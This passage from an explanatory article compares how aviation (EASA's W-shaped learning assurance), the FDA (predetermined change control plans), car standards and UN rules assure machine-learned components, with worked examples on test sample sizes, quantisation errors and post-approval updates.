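The second stage is the hardest to do well. Suppose the camera takes 20 images a second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second, so that it takes about 31 images between 3 metres and 1.44 metres from the corner. If the misses were independent, even a detector that missed the corner in half of all images would miss it in all 31 less than once in a billion approaches. But the images are nearly identical, so whatever hides the corner in the first will probably hide it in the rest. A team that sets its requirement per image could easily meet it and still have a robot that regularly misses one particular corner. The requirement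 therefore has to be set per corner, and the team needs about 3,000 different approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the detector meets it. One office building may not have enough corners to provide that many different approaches.

### The W-shaped process in aviation

Aircraft engineers have a strict version of the V-model. For the most critical software, they trace each requirement down to the code and trace the code back up to check that every part of it serves a requirement. They can't do this for a neural network, because no individual parameter corresponds to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which shifts much of the attention from the code to the data and the training. This process is drawn as a W because engineers go down and up the V twice. EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean described it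 in a joint report in 2020, and EASA developed it in later guidance.

Suppose a company wants a camera to find the runway and help pilots line up. As in the V-model, the engineers start with requirements from the aircraft's systems. They also describe the conditions in which the component must work, such as runway types, weather and approach angles.

On the way down, engineers specify and collect the images, check that these cover the conditions, and keep training data apart from test data. They also choose the type of network, the training method and the measure of success. At the bottom, they train the model. On the first climb, to the middle peak of the W, they verify the trained model. They use the test images to check whether it performs well on runways that were not in the training data and whether small changes in an image cause errors.

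On the second descent, engineers convert the model into software for the aircraft's computer, which usually has less memory and power than the machines used for training. To save space, they may round the model's numbers. Suppose the detector reports a runway when its score is above 0.5, and an image of a runway in haze scores 0.502. If the aircraft's computer stores scores in steps of 1/128, it rounds this to exactly 0.5, and the installed model misses a runway that the trained model detected. On the second climb, engineers therefore test the converted model again on the aircraft's own hardware, then combine it with the other systems and check it against the original requirements.

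Only the learned component follows the W-shaped process. The rest of the aircraft follows the existing process, and the component rejoins it at the top right of the W.

The middle peak is where the evidence is weakest. A standard result in statistics, Hoeffding's inequality, shows how many test images engineers need if they assume nothing about the error rate. The chance that a fixed model's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than ε after n independent tests is at most

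e^(−2nε²).

To be 95% confident that the true error rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points above the measured one, engineers need about 1.5 million images (n = ln(20) / (2 × 0.001²)). Images from one landing are not independent, so they might need that many landings. They can manage with fewer if the model makes very few errors. The calculation also assumes that the test images are a fair sample of future flights, which no formula can guarantee.

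EASA's 2024 concept paper also covers only systems that assist people or work with them, and only models that finish learning before approval. It excludes aircraft that make their own decisions with no pilot, so aviation has a detailed process for learned components but has put off the harder question of autonomy. In late 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications based on this work.

Two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States, are jointly writing their own standard for the same purpose, which they call ED-324 and ARP6983 respectively. They began in 2019 and were still working on drafts in 2025. During those years, a company developing a runway detector had to agree on much of the method with the authority case by case.

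### Changes the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has gone furthest in dealing with changes after approval. Normally, a company that significantly changes a medical device has to apply again. Under a 2022 law, the company can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency finalised its guidance on such plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

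The plan has three parts. A hypothetical program illustrates how they work together. It marks chest X-rays that show a possible collapsed lung so that a doctor looks at those first.

The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining the program on new X-rays to reduce false alarms, or making it work with another manufacturer's X-ray machines. The company can't simply write "improve performance", because the FDA wants changes specific enough to verify. Letting the program make the diagnosis by itself would change its intended use and need a new application.

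The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the program, test each new version, and deliver the update to users. It also states the pass marks for the tests. For this program, the company might promise to test each new version on 400 X-rays of collapsed lungs that it has not used for training, and to release the version only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is above 90%.

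The impact assessment compares the device with and without the changes, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. It also has to cover the combined effect of the changes. For example, new images might reduce false alarms on the old machines but increase them on the new ones.

Suppose a retrained version finds 376 of the 400 collapsed lungs, or 94%. The confidence interval runs from about 91.7% to 96.3%, so the version passes and the company can release it the same week. But 40 of the 400 images came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too ill to move, and the version missed 12 of those, or 30%. Like any specification, a protocol can omit a requirement, and this one should have included a separate pass mark for portable machines. Because the FDA authorises the plan in advance, it has to spot the omission before it has seen any results.

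This approach suits medical images because errors are common enough to count. Four hundred X-rays are enough to measure a miss rate of several per cent, whereas a carmaker would need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to measure a death rate. A carmaker could still use such a plan for a narrow function. For example, it could commit in advance to testing every new version on 3,000 recorded encounters with school buses, including some in which remote staff have to answer a question. Passing these tests would not show that the update was harmless in other situations.

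### How the approaches compare

| | Kept | Added | Iteration before approval | Changes after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO and UL standards for cars | Hazard analysis, integrity levels, verification and validation | Search for unsafe behaviour without faults, requirements for data, whole-vehicle safety case | Expected, especially under ISO 21448 | The manufacturer analyses the change and renews the affected evidence |
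| UN rules for cars | Approval before sale (1958 agreement), and existing vehicle regulations | Audited safety management, safety case, checks on simulators, monitoring | Left to the manufacturer | The safety management system covers them, and some need a new or extended approval |
| EASA | The V-model for everything except the learned component | A second descent and climb, for data, training and conversion | Built in, since a failed check sends engineers back to the data or training | A design change, for which engineers repeat the affected steps |
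| FDA | Risk management, design controls and review before sale | A plan for future changes | Left to the manufacturer | Free within the authorised plan, otherwise possibly a new application |
| AMLAS | The system lifecycle around the component | Six stages for the learned component | Explicit at every stage | Engineers repeat the stages that the change affects |

The approval schemes differ mainly in the last column. None of them prevents a company from building ten prototypes before it applies, but the procedures for a company that finds a mistake in its specification after approval vary widely. The UN rules already distinguish between software in cars on the road and software in new ones. GlobalAutoRegs reports that manufacturers may apply for a separate approval to distinguish the two, and that authorities should avoid repeating tests where possible.

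In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed going further by having carmakers adopt an "AI management system", with procedures for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would check the procedures, and carmakers would not need a new approval for each updated model. The FDA's plan looks similar, but it limits which changes a company can make and sets a pass mark for each. Under the Dutch proposal, authorities would mostly trust the process, which is weak evidence about any particular update. A combination would be easier to defend, with the management system for routine updates and fixed tests for the functions most likely to kill someone.

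*Closing the gaps*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, assumes that some uncertainty will remain when an automated car goes into service. It proposes criteria for deciding when to deploy such a system and how to keep assuring it afterwards, and looks for the causes of uncertainty in management and regulation as well as in the technology. If that assumption is right, approving a system includes a decision to keep collecting evidence, and the authority should state which results would make it withdraw the approval.

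Some developers now use one model for the entire driving task, from camera images to steering, which could disrupt all of these arrangements. AMLAS and the W-shaped process both begin with a component that has a definable job, such as finding corners or runways, but a single driving model has no separate corner detector for engineers to write requirements for. Japan raised this with the UN working group in October 2026, listing the difficulty of seeing how such a model reaches a decision, reproducing its behaviour and finding the root cause of an accident. A team could still test the whole car, but it would lose the step of tracing a dangerous outcome to one misunderstanding and writing a requirement against it.

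Japan has proposed identifying the problems first, then discussing possible requirements for such systems, and then amending the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the working group foresees at least two rounds of amendments in its next phase, so manufacturers should expect their lifecycle requirements to change while they are still developing the cars.
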